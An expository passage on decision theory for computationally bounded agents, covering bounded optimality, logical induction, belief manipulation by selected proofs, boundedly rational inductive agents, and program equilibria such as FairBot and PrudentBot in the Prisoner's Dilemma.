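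Russell and Subramanian's answer is to have the designer do the optimising in advance. The mail sorter doesn't have to decide how long to think, because it runs its classifiers in a fixed order. The designer has to find that order only once, so the computation needed to find it is spread over all the letters the machine will ever sort. The regress remains, because the designer must still decide how long to look for a good program. That decision hardly matters for the mail sorter, where the search is quick, but it can matter a great deal in other cases. John Binder showed that an algorithm may need exponentially many queries to find the best sequence if it can learn about an arbitrary distribution of deadlines only by querying its values one at a time.

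An agent can also roughly estimate the value of its computations. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) explains that choosing computations optimally is intractable, but that some reasoning about them can be better than none. It cites work by Nicholas Hay and others, whose planners considered only the immediate benefit of each computation but outperformed planners that did not reason about their computations.

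### Putting a price on computation

Russell and Subramanian give the agent a fixed machine. In *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011), Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass instead let the agent choose any program from some set, and reduce its utility according to the program's complexity. Complexity may mean running time, memory, size, or how hard the program is to think of. The agent picks the program with the highest expected utility after this reduction.

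In one example, the agent has to say whether a number below 2^40 is prime. A correct answer is worth 10 and passing is worth 1, but any program that takes more than 2^20 steps incurs a penalty of 10. If the number is chosen at random, a program that always answers "not prime" is right 96% of the time, because only about one such number in 27 is prime. If primes and composites are equally likely, the best program the agent knows may average little more than 1, mostly by passing. Learning of an algorithm that is always correct and fast enough would then be worth almost 9.

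This calculation depends on the agent choosing its program before it sees the number. If the only question were whether 8,633 is prime, the best program would print "not prime" and stop. An agent that doesn't know the answer can't tell that this program is best, so Halpern and Pass, like Lipman, include impossible states in which a composite number is prime.

Taking account of the computation a decision requires also explains why people pay for information that doesn't change their beliefs about what they want to know. Halpern and Pass imagine a secret worth $1,000,000 in a safe whose combination has 40 binary digits. The first 20 digits give no information about the secret, so the usual formula for the value of information assigns them a value of zero. But an agent with time to try only 2^20 combinations has about a one-in-a-million chance of opening the safe without those digits and is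 certain to open it with them. The digits therefore raise its expected winnings from about $1 to $1,000,000.

Some apparent mistakes may also be sensible ways to save effort. Suppose someone has to guess which of two equally likely things is true, and each piece of evidence points the right way 70% of the time. Going by the majority, the person is right 70% of the time after one piece, 78.4% after three and 83.7% after five. If a correct guess is worth 1 and the effort of taking in each piece subtracts 0.03, the net values are 0.67, 0.694 and 0.687. Someone who has to fix the number in advance should stop at three and ignore everything later, which would look like giving too much weight to first impressions. Halpern and Pass use similar reasoning to explain how two people with different starting beliefs can hear the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions, because each stops listening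 once sufficiently confident.

The agent still needs probabilities for how fast and how accurate each program is, and finding these can take a lot of computation. *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) acknowledges that once we take this computation into account too, it is no longer obvious what counts as an optimal decision.

### Human thought as a use of limited resources

The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths call a related approach "resource-rational analysis". They treat human thinking as the best use of limited computational resources and ask which apparent errors this would explain.

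A well-known experiment uses this puzzle: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much is the ball? Many intelligent people say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost only 90 cents more. The correct answer is 5 cents. Psychologists compared such puzzles with versions that have no tempting wrong answer. Thorstad reports that people took longer over the tempting versions and felt less sure of their answers, which suggests that they noticed a risk of error. People tend not to make the mistake when the bat-and-ball puzzle uses different numbers.

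These findings fit the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against the risk of error. Suppose a quick answer is wrong in one problem out of ten, an error loses 1 point, and the effort of a full check is equivalent to losing 0.2 points. Checking every answer would then lose twice as many points as it saved. People who skip checks for this reason will sometimes say 10 cents. But the findings don't show that people check exactly as often as they should. To test that, an experimenter would have to measure separately how much people mind the effort of thinking, because choosing that value afterwards to fit the data can make almost any behaviour look optimal.

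Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, limit memory rather than penalize computation. They model a person as a machine that has a fixed number of internal states and makes repeated decisions in a changing world. They prove that a simple family of such machines approaches the best possible payoff as the number of states grows, provided the world changes rarely enough. They also report that these machines behave as people did in a series of tasks run by Ido Erev, Eyal Ert and Alvin Roth.

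Simon called behaviour procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. By that standard, answering "10 cents" could be rational. Thorstad disagrees, arguing that a good policy for when to check one's reasoning can still produce bad reasoning and a false belief, and that people are right to withdraw their answer when someone points out the error. A designer can accept this distinction between a policy and the reasoning it produces and still choose the same program, because a program that never made such errors might spend too much time checking.

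### Logic as one computation among others

Russell and Subramanian deliberately don't require an agent to reason logically. They say its behavior matters first. Their mail sorter has limited resources and provably runs the best program available to it, but it makes no deductions. So the stronger reading of Hutter's 2002 remark, that every optimal agent with limited resources must use logic, is false for at least some machines and tasks.

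Logical deduction can still be worth the time it takes. Lipman's model doesn't specify what kind of computation the agent performs, and he mentions deriving formulas in a formal system as one example. An agent should then take a step of deduction when the expected improvement outweighs the time required, just as the mail sorter does when it runs a second classifier. If a proof takes 100 seconds and shows that a method 3 seconds faster always gives the same answer, it saves time overall from the 34th use onwards. For an agent that will use the method only ten times, the proof takes longer than it saves. The designers of language models face a similar trade-off when they decide how long a model may reason before it answers.

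The best program also depends on the range of problems it must handle. A machine that only has to determine whether numbers up to 10,000 are prime can store every answer in 1,250 bytes and look them up. For all numbers of up to 20 digits, the table would take more than 10 billion gigabytes, so the program has to calculate. It can use a fast test that mathematicians have proved reliable, even if it cannot follow the proof. It is worthwhile for the program to search for a proof itself only when it meets problems its designer did not foresee and the result is likely to save more computing time than the search takes.

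Bounded optimality also lets us measure real programs by AIXI's standard. If p(E) in Russell and Subramanian's formula is AIXI's prior, and utility is total reward over a fixed lifetime, AIXI is the perfectly rational agent. No computer can run AIXI, but among the programs that a given computer can run, one has the highest expected reward under the same prior. That program is at least as good as every other program the computer can run, whereas AIXItl is only guaranteed to be at least as good as programs that have suitable proofs. Nobody knows how to find the best program, or whether it would use logic.

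The best program for limited hardware need not look like AIXI with some parts changed to use less computation. Suppose that letters arrive at random intervals of between 0 and 3 seconds. The slow classifier is the most accurate, but it never finishes before the next letter arrives, so it scores 0. The quick one scores 0.47. Russell and Subramanian suspect, but say they have not proved, that designs that would find the right answer given enough time are often poor starting points for designs that have to act on time. Horvitz wanted a system's performance to approach the optimum as its resources grow, but two programs can earn nearly the same reward while working in entirely different ways.

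Limits can even change which behaviour is best. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. When two unlimited players know how many rounds they will play, the only equilibrium, an outcome neither can improve on by changing strategy alone, is to defect in every round. Abraham Neyman's theorem, which Russell and Subramanian regard as a result about bounded optimality, shows that players with limited memory also have an equilibrium in which they cooperate in almost every round, so they can do better than unlimited players. The limit need not be tight, since the number of internal states only has to be less than exponential in the number of rounds.

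## Agents that bet on unproved mathematical statements

To decide whether a computation is worth doing, an agent needs probabilities for its possible results. When an agent had ruled out 23 of the 24 primes that might divide 8,633, number theory gave a probability of 0.024 that the last one would. Few mathematical questions come with such a figure, and the laws of probability don't provide one, since they give every theorem a probability of 1 from the start. In 2013 Hutter and several co-authors defined a prior over logical sentences, but Sawin and Abram Demski showed that it has no computable approximation.

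*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a standard that a program can meet. Under this standard, an agent may be incoherent on any given day, as long as nobody with limited computing time can keep making money from it forever.

### A market in sentences

As in the Dutch book argument, the agent's probabilities serve as prices, in this case for shares that pay $1 if a sentence is true. Each day the agent publishes its prices and has to buy or sell shares at those prices. A separate program, the deductive process, releases theorems over time. For example, by day n it might have released every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.

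The agent's customers, called traders, are also programs. On day n, a trader places orders that can depend on all the prices so far, including that day's. It may use more computing steps each day to choose its orders, but the number of steps must not grow faster than a fixed power of n. In one example, a trader buys four shares of "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents each. It also sells three shares of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents each and one share of Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) at 98 cents. The orders cost a net $2.47. Once the deductive process has released "1 + 1 = 2", the trader's profit is $1.53 if Goldbach's conjecture is false and $0.53 if it is true.

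Some of a trader's shares may concern sentences that are still undecided, so Garrabrant and colleagues value its holdings under every assignment of true and false that propositional logic cannot rule out from the theorems released so far. A trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit over time. An agent is a logical inductor if no trader that keeps to the time limit can exploit its prices.

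Suppose an agent always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem is proved on day 10, the trader has never had more than $5 at risk and then gains 50 cents a day forever, so the agent is not a logical inductor. Traders can also profit from sentences nobody will ever prove. If the axioms prove "A or B" but neither A nor B, then ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost $5 and are worth at least $10.

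This requirement is weaker than the one in the Dutch book argument. The agent that paid 0.70 for a ticket on 8,633 being prime took a sure loss, and a logical inductor can also take sure losses, even thousands of them. But it cannot keep losing forever to a fast program that takes only limited risk.

### Remote digits of π

Suppose the nth sentence is "the digit of π at position Ack(n, n) is a 7", where Ack is the Ackermann function. This function grows extremely fast. Ack(3, 3) is 61, but Ack(4, 4) has far too many digits to write down. The sentences are short, but it soon becomes hopeless to settle them by calculation.

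Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 10 cents, provided that no fast method can pick out positions where 7s are more or less common than usual. If the price stayed at 15 cents, a trader could sell a share, wait for the deductive process to settle the sentence, and then sell another, gaining 5 cents a share on average. Nobody has proved that the digits of π meet this condition. If a fast program could predict them, some trader would use it, and the prices would have to follow its predictions. The price of each sentence still goes to $0 or $1 once the deductive process settles it.

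The prices can also become accurate long before the proofs are found. Suppose a fast program writes out an endless list of theorems whose proofs take 1 day to find, then 10 days, then 100, and so on. The proof of the tenth theorem takes a billion days, but the price of the nth theorem on day n still approaches $1. If it kept falling below 90 cents, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, collect $1 and buy again, gaining at least 10 cents each time with less than a dollar at risk. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often stated results without proof. After verifying enough of them, Hardy could reasonably believe the next one before checking it.

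Similar arguments show that the prices eventually conform to logical relations. If a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, the prices of the three possible answers for the nth input will add up to nearly $1 by day n, even if running the program on that input would take much longer.

Good probabilities don't always match how often sentences turn out to be true, however. An agent might have to price sentences in groups of 1, 10, 100 and so on, where the sentences in each group are all true if a different remote digit of π is even, and all false otherwise. If the agent can't predict the digits, it should price every sentence at 50 cents. But if the group of a billion turns out to be true, at least 90% of all the sentences so far will have been true. Garrabrant and colleagues can therefore guarantee that prices match the frequency of truth only where that frequency settles down, or where the agent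 learns how earlier sentences turned out before it has to price the next one.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

Each day's prices depend on the traders' orders, which depend on those same prices, and this circularity can make it impossible to find suitable prices. For example, a trader could buy the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" when its price is below 50 cents and sell it otherwise. This trader profits at any price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require a trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. A trader that buys below 50 cents and sells above it must then buy less and less as the price approaches 50 cents, and at some price it does not trade.

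Their algorithm uses this fact every day:

1. It takes the first n traders from a list of all of them. No program can tell in general which other programs are fast enough, so the list pairs every program with every possible time limit, and the algorithm stops any run that exceeds its limit.
2. It gives each trader budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and combines all the resulting orders. The orders of trader k with budget b have weight 2^(−k−b).
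3. It searches for prices at which these combined orders can gain at most a tiny amount, however the undecided sentences turn out.

The weights ensure that the combined orders never lose more than $2 in total. If a single trader could exploit the market, the combination could too, because it includes a fixed fraction of that trader's orders and can lose only a limited amount on the rest. But the algorithm chooses prices that keep the combination's profit bounded, so no trader can exploit the market.

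This design uses logic in two places. The deductive process proves theorems, and the algorithm uses propositional logic to value the traders' holdings. The traders need not prove anything or interpret the sentences they bet on. Even if the algorithm received only messages such as "sentence 92305 or sentence 19666 is true", it would still learn to price all sentences of arithmetic. Proofs give this agent feedback on its guesses, much as observations do for AIXI. In AIXItl and the Gödel machine, proofs instead determine which program takes control.

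The prices become fully coherent only in the limit. Each price converges, and the limiting prices give every theorem a probability of 1 and obey the laws of probability for sentences that the axioms don't settle. They also give every finite sequence of bits at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's prior gives it. However, no program can compute how long the prices take to converge. If a program could compute, for any theorem and any threshold below $1, a day after which the theorem's price stays above that threshold, it could decide whether any sentence is a theorem. It would search at the same time for a proof and for a price below one of the thresholds after the corresponding day. One search would always succeed, because the price of a sentence that isn't a theorem converges to less than $1.

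*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that the theory also doesn't establish limits on what a bounded reasoner can achieve, or give usable estimates of how much computation it needs for a task. The algorithm runs through every possible trader by brute force, and Garrabrant and colleagues describe its running time as "abysmal". The algorithm also cannot be directed at a question that matters for a decision, so someone who wanted to know about Goldbach's conjecture could only let it run and wait. Garrabrant and colleagues suggested that a version with a few very fast traders and approximate prices might work in a limited domain, but they had not tested this.

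### Misleading an agent with true theorems

A Bayesian agent can start with a computable prior over sentences and update it by Bayes' rule after each proof. Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2016) showed that someone who chooses which proofs such an agent sees can push its beliefs almost anywhere without saying anything false.

The simplest version of the argument is mainly due to Scott Garrabrant. Let A be a sentence about which the agent is uncertain. There must be some theorem B that the agent would still consider no more than 50% likely if it learned that A was true. Otherwise, a program could use the agent's probabilities given A to separate all the theorems from all the sentences that the axioms refute, which is impossible.

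The manipulator now proves "A implies B", which is a theorem because B is. This rules out the cases in which A is true and B is false, and by the agent's own lights those make up at least half of the probability of A. It rules out none of the cases in which A is false. The odds of A therefore fall by at least half:

new odds of A = P(A and B) / P(not-A) ≤ ½ · P(A) / P(not-A)

If the agent starts at even odds, ten such proofs reduce its probability for A to less than 0.001. Proofs of the form "not-A implies C" then raise it again, and the manipulator can repeat the cycle for as long as A remains unsettled. The agent may be almost certain that A is false shortly before someone proves it true. Demski compares the effect to learning of the Banach–Tarski paradox, which may make someone doubt the axiom of choice. The paradox is that, given this axiom, one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces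 and reassemble them into two balls, each the same size as the original.

A manipulator with less computing power can use theorems that shift the odds by smaller amounts. In *You can't beat a troll by predicting it*, Demski sketches a result suggesting that such manipulation is fairly easy. Demski's main worry was that an agent might mislead itself. If it searches for proofs, it has to choose where to look, and finding them in an unlucky order could have the same effect as being shown them in a malicious one.

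The agent's mistake is to ignore how the proofs it sees were selected. Someone who sees only red balls taken from a pit should draw different conclusions depending on whether a prankster chose them or they were drawn at random. *An Untrollable Mathematician* presents Sam Eisenstat's solution, a prior over both the truth of sentences and the order in which the agent will hear them. The prior assumes that nature announces sentences one at a time, drawing them at random from a fixed distribution and skipping any that contradict earlier ones in propositional logic. The agent then updates on the fact that a sentence was announced next, as well as on its truth.

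If nature draws A with probability 0.001, the agent can never give A a lower probability than that while A is undecided, because A might be the next announcement. Likewise, the chance of drawing not-A keeps the probability of A from getting too close to 1. The agent's beliefs also converge, and the limit depends only on which sentences it eventually hears, not on their order. But these bounds protect few sentences well because, as a commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* objected, the probabilities of the draws can sum to at most 1. No more than 1,000 sentences can therefore have a probability of 0.001 or higher of being drawn, and a manipulator could move the agent's probabilities for the rest over a wider range.

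Logical inductors resist endless manipulation without such a prior. If someone made a price swing forever between 20 and 80 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high each time, so the swings must eventually stop, whatever order the theorems come in, though they may last a very long time. The price changes are not exact Bayesian updates on the theorems. In *Is logic epistemically appropriate?*, Demski argues that an agent that noticed this would want to change itself, because by its present estimates, any predictable departure from Bayes' rule lowers its expected utility. It would then replace the method that protects it with one that a manipulator can exploit.

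Demski took seriously the argument that this problem is a reason to stop representing beliefs in logic, but did not accept it. The problem arises because a belief expressed in logic has endless consequences, and a designer could instead restrict the agent to models whose consequences it can finish computing. Demski objected that approximations of Solomonoff's prior may have a similar problem when they add new models while running, and that logic gives an agent a way to reason about its own reasoning that other representations may lack.

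### Judging hypotheses by their promises

A logical inductor produces probabilities but no decisions. An agent could use those probabilities to maximise expected utility, but it would need estimates for actions it doesn't take, and these cause problems when something in the environment predicts the agent's behaviour. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) instead judge an agent by how well it learns to choose, without requiring it to have beliefs about logical sentences.

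One of their examples is a choice between two options. Option 1 pays the digit at position 10^100 of π in binary, which is 0 or 1. Option 2 pays 0.6. An ideal Bayesian would know the digit, but for an agent that can't predict it better than chance, option 2 seems clearly right.

The agent faces an endless series of decision problems, each with a finite set of options and a reward between 0 and 1. For each problem, it chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get. It considers a list of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within some time limit. Each hypothesis outputs a recommended option and a promised reward. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, if it meets two conditions.

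The first is that it doesn't overestimate in the long run. If eₜ is its estimate in round t and rₜ is the reward it gets, then as T grows, the limit of the average must satisfy

(1/T) · Σ(t ≤ T) (eₜ − rₜ) ≤ 0

The second condition concerns hypotheses that promise more than the agent's own estimate. If a hypothesis does this in only finitely many rounds, the agent may ignore it. If it does so infinitely often, the agent must have evidence against it from a set of tests, which are rounds in which the agent took the recommended option. The record of the hypothesis is the sum of

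reward received − reward promised

over those tests. For the agent to keep rejecting the hypothesis, this record has to fall without limit.

For example, suppose that in each round the agent can take either a new remote binary digit of π or a known amount x. One hypothesis always recommends x and promises exactly x. This promise always holds, so the hypothesis's record stays at 0, and the agent's estimate must eventually be at least x in every round. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, they average 0.5 in this hypothesis's tests, so its record rises, and the agent's estimate must eventually be at least 0.49. The same holds for 0.499 and so on. The agent's estimate must therefore be at least the larger of x and 0.5 in the limit, and because the agent must not overestimate, it must receive at least that much on average. If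 x alternates between 0.3 and 0.6, the agent must average 0.55, which it can do only by taking the digit when x is 0.3 and x when it is 0.6, apart from a vanishing share of rounds. Always taking x would average 0.45, and always taking the digit would average 0.5.

A hypothesis that promised 0.9 for the digit would lose about 0.4 per test. The agent could reject it almost every time but would have to keep testing it occasionally.

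Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the balance of its account. The highest bidder determines the agent's choice and estimate, pays its bid and collects the reward. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance, for example 1/(n·i²) for hypothesis i in round n. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, which prevents overestimation in the long run, but each hypothesis's cumulative allowance grows without limit, so it can always eventually pay for another test. In the first million rounds, hypothesis 1 receives about 14.4, enough for about 36 tests that each lose 0.4.

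Their theorems show what this costs and what it achieves:

- If every hypothesis takes at most on the order of g(t) steps in round t, the agent needs only slightly more, by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes. Except in trivial cases, it can't manage within the hypotheses' own time limit.
- If the agent can quickly identify an option that guarantees at least a certain reward, its average reward in the long run is at least the average guarantee. It therefore can't lose money indefinitely to someone who offers it bad bets when it could have walked away with a sure amount.
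- If an option's payoffs look random to any method within a suitable time limit, the agent earns at least their mean on average. This covers the lottery on π.

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove results about games between such agents, which concern agents that have to predict each other.

Compared with Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality, this theory gives designers a general way to build agents but a weaker guarantee. A BRIA need not take the 0.6 the first time it faces the lottery, and the theorems do not specify how many rounds it will need. A BRIA also aims only at the reward in the current round. In a world where some mistakes are permanent, testing every hypothesis infinitely often could be as dangerous as the extra exploration of Lattimore's BayesExp. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether the theory can help build better real systems, and whether one can strengthen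 it to require coherent beliefs as well.

The definition of a BRIA doesn't mention proofs. A hypothesis may search for proofs and base its promises on them, but the agent judges it by its rewards, as it does every other hypothesis.

### Practice before the first real trial

Demski nevertheless thinks that a theory of bounded agents should include reasoning, and argued for this in a 2019 online discussion by comparing logic with prediction. Although an agent ultimately wants reward, it can learn a great deal before it has to act if it also judges its methods by how well they predict what it observes. Reasoning lets it learn even earlier, from puzzles it sets itself about situations it has not yet observed. Someone who has just learned the rules of chess, for example, can improve by thinking through possible games. An agent could also test ways of reasoning on programs it can run, then apply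 the ones that work to programs that would take too long to run.

Vanessa Kosoy, who also works on the theory of agents, replied that one should start from the performance one wants to guarantee. A typical guarantee limits an agent's regret, which is how much less reward it earns than the best strategy would have. If such a guarantee requires logic, that is a reason to include it, but it isn't enough that intelligent agents seem to reason. Kosoy could see how better prediction leads to better actions but wasn't convinced that logic does. Kosoy also doubted that using logic to prove things about programs an agent can't run would lead to anything tractable that a simpler method without logic couldn't do.

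Kosoy proposed an alternative called Turing reinforcement learning, in which the agent is connected to a computer. The agent can have the computer run any program for a limited time, and its prior includes the assumption that the answers will be consistent. The agent can hypothesize that some part of the environment behaves like a certain program without describing the rest.

Such an agent might find shortcuts that AIXItl could use only with a proof. From relatively few observations, it could learn that part of the environment follows a short program that is too slow to be useful. It would need many more observations to directly learn a longer, faster program with the same outputs. So the agent uses its free time to run both programs on many inputs, comes to expect them to agree, and then relies on the fast one. It doesn't need a proof that they always agree, because to earn reward it needs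 them to agree only in the cases it meets. Kosoy hoped to prove that such an agent learns well if it has enough observations for the physical part of a hypothesis and enough computed examples for the mathematical part, but called the idea half-baked and had not worked out the details.

Kosoy had already developed a theory of mathematical probabilities that doesn't use sentences at all. Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, begins with a car whose licence plate reads 7614829. A friend bets that the number is composite and offers ten to one. Around that size, about one number in 16 is prime. This number is odd and not divisible by 3 or 5, which raises the chance:

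0.063 × 2 × 3/2 × 5/4 ≈ 0.24

Kosoy rounds earlier and gets 22%. Either figure is well above the 1/11 needed to make the bet worth taking. The number is in fact 271 × 28,099, so the friend wins.

A direct calculation would settle this bet in a known amount of time. Kosoy finds it much less clear what a probability would mean for "there are no odd perfect numbers", because nobody knows how long a bet on it would take to settle, or whether it ever would. The theory therefore covers families of yes-or-no questions, with a probability distribution over the questions of each size k. A fast program P that estimates the answers is optimal if, for every other fast program Q,

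average squared error of P ≤ average squared error of Q + ε(k)

where ε(k) shrinks quickly towards zero. If 24% of the questions have the answer "yes" and no fast program can tell which, an estimate of 0.24 has an average squared error of about 0.18, compared with 0.24 for always answering 0 and 0.25 for always answering 0.5. Computers do have fast tests for primes, so the best estimator for large primes simply gives the right answer. But if there are functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse, as most cryptography assumes, then for some questions the best fast estimate is always 1/2.

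Kosoy proves that, under suitable conditions, these estimates behave like probabilities. Among questions with estimates near 0.3, about 30% have the answer "yes". The estimates for two incompatible possibilities add up to the estimate that one or the other holds, and conditional estimates follow the usual rule for conditional probability. Finding the best estimator is harder. One of Kosoy's existence theorems covers every problem, but its estimator needs extra information for each question size, in effect the best short program for that size. The other gives an ordinary program, but requires a fast way to generate sample questions along with answers that are right on average. For example, one can multiply two random primes and ask whether the smaller one ends in 7. Whoever chose the primes knows the answer, but it may be very hard to work out from the product. This estimator generates many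 such questions, tries all short programs on them, and uses the one with the smallest squared error.

This is practice on self-made puzzles, as Demski recommended, but it involves no axioms or proofs, and neither does a chess program's practice against itself. Demski's argument therefore supports practising on computations more than it supports deduction. Demski agreed that the agent with a computer would capture some of the idea, and attributed part of the disagreement to different aims. Demski also wanted to explain how people can estimate the probability of a conjecture, and valued logical induction for showing what it would mean to do this well, even though no one could run the algorithm. Kosoy credited logical induction with encouraging a move towards hypotheses that describe only part of the world, but did not think logic was the important part of it.

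Neither side has proved the claim in dispute. Demski didn't state a conjecture precise enough to test, and no theorem from either side compares the rewards of bounded agents with and without logic. Kosoy's estimators and the BRIA show that an agent can bet sensibly on mathematical facts without beliefs about formal sentences, at least when the bets can be settled. Logical induction also covers sentences that no calculation settles, but Garrabrant and colleagues did not show that assigning probabilities to those sentences helps an agent earn more reward.

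The question can matter when an agent has to act before it has any feedback from the case. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine 2026) gives the example of an agent that can read an unfamiliar program's code and has to judge whether the program will cooperate before it can prove the answer. A BRIA would learn to judge this from the rewards of repeated encounters. A logical inductor could learn from theorems about similar programs before the first encounter, although nobody knows how many it would need.

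## Agents that face copies and predictors of themselves

Judging an unfamiliar program from its code is harder for an agent when that program is also judging the agent. This is relevant to the first part of Hutter's claim, that an agent with unlimited computation can decide without logic. AIXI's formula treats the agent and its environment as separate machines that exchange messages. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant use the term "embedded agent" for an agent that is instead part of the world it reasons about, so that world may contain copies of the agent or other agents that predict it.

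Suppose two programs play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each can read the other's code before it moves. Both start with 1 point, and a player that cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other 3. Two cooperators end with 3 points each, and two defectors with 1 each. If only one defects, it ends with 4 and the cooperator with 0. If the players couldn't read each other's code, each would do better by defecting, whatever the other did. Because they can read it, each can make its move depend on the program it faces, so a program that defects may lose the other's cooperation.

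### Why AIXI has no hypothesis about its own copy

All of AIXI's hypotheses are programs, and no program computes AIXI's actions. AIXI therefore doesn't consider any world that contains a second AIXI, as Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). The usual guarantee that a Bayesian agent's predictions converge to the correct ones requires a "grain of truth", which means that the prior gives the true world a positive probability. Without it, two AIXIs that play each other repeatedly might never learn to predict each other, although both have unlimited computation.

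AIXI may still do well in particular cases. If its copy defects in every round, a short program predicts that. AIXI also has the hypothesis that the other player always makes the same move as AIXI, which would make cooperating worth 3 and defecting worth 1. But in a single game AIXI has no experience that favours this hypothesis, and it cannot reach the hypothesis by recognising the other player as a copy.

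Suppose that two Bayesian players each consider a set of strategies the other might follow, and player 1's best strategy is not in player 2's set. Adding it does not help, because player 2's predictions then change, and its best strategy may become one that player 1 does not consider. Adding that one may change player 1's best strategy, and so on. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small set that avoids this loop when the game is repeated. Each strategy in the set cooperates until a fixed round or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and then always defects. A Bayesian player who considers only these strategies will always play one of them. If we add tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, the best strategy is no longer in the set.

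### Cooperation by proof

CliqueBot is a simple program that compares its source code with the other player's and cooperates only if the two are identical. If both players submit CliqueBot, neither could gain by submitting a different program. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium. But CliqueBot defects against a version of itself that has one extra comment.

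*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes FairBot, a program whose choice depends on what its opponent does, however the opponent's code is written. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that the opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

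Two FairBots cooperate with each other. This is harder to predict, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so it seems that both will search in vain for a proof and defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, Critch included, got the outcome wrong at first.

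In fact the two FairBots cooperate, because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. It holds for any sentence S:

If the axioms prove "if S is provable, then S is true", then the axioms prove S.

A system that proves only truths can prove its own reliability about a sentence S, meaning "if S is provable, then S is true", only if it can prove S itself. For example, let S be "8,633 is prime". If the system proved this conditional for S, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove that 8,633 is prime, which is false.

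For the two FairBots, let S be "both FairBots cooperate". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that S has a proof.
2. Each FairBot will then find a proof that the other cooperates, because it searches through all proofs.
3. Both therefore cooperate, so S is true.
4. The axioms are strong enough to carry out steps 1 to 3, so they prove "if S is provable, then S is true".
5. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove S. Both FairBots find a proof and cooperate.

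The theorem follows from a sentence L that refers to itself: "if L is provable, then S is true". Suppose L is provable. The axioms then also prove that L is provable, since any actual proof can be verified from them, and the two results together give a proof of S. By the theorem's premise, S is then true. So if L is provable, S is true, which is what L states. This reasoning is a proof of L, so L is provable, and S follows.

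Whether Löb's theorem leads to mutual cooperation or mutual defection depends on which move the designer makes conditional on a proof. A program called CupodBot defects if it can prove that its opponent defects, and cooperates otherwise. The argument for mutual cooperation, with the two moves exchanged, shows that two CupodBots defect against each other.

FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate with everyone, so it earns 3 when it could earn 4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with FairBot and with a copy of itself. But proving that FairBot defects against a defector means proving that FairBot's search will fail, which requires assuming that the axioms are consistent. By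 Gödel's theorem, the axioms cannot prove their own consistency, so PrudentBot checks its second condition in a stronger system that adds the first system's consistency as an axiom.

### Proofs of limited length

FairBot's search may go on forever, so one could not submit it as a working program. Critch's version considers only proofs of at most k characters. Critch proved a form of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that two such FairBots cooperate if k is large enough. If k is too small, both defect. The two programs can have different code and different limits. Levine lists the required size of k as an open problem.

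*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, November 2026) specifies a proof system and formalises the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines. The formalisation includes the limited form of Löb's theorem and the result that two FairBots cooperate.

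Duclaux and colleagues also settled the open problem of what happens when FairBot meets CupodBot. They showed that FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates for every k. In their system, cooperation and defection are constants with interchangeable roles. Swapping them throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length, and swapping them throughout FairBot's code gives CupodBot. A program and its swapped version therefore always make opposite moves against each other. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot must defect and CupodBot must cooperate.

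Outcomes are known for 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs. The other nine depend on the length of the proof needed to show that a proof search fails. A search through all proofs of up to k characters is finite, so if it fails, the system can prove that it does, but this proof may itself need more than k characters. Suppose a program cooperates with everyone except CupodBot, which it identifies by searching for a proof that the opponent has CupodBot's code. It cooperates with FairBot because that search fails. FairBot cooperates in return only if it finds a proof of at most k characters that a search with the same limit fails, and nobody knows whether one exists. The same question decides whether two PrudentBots with limited proofs cooperate. A PrudentBot with unlimited proofs could use a stronger proof system, but PrudentBots with limited proofs would still face the length limit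 in that system.

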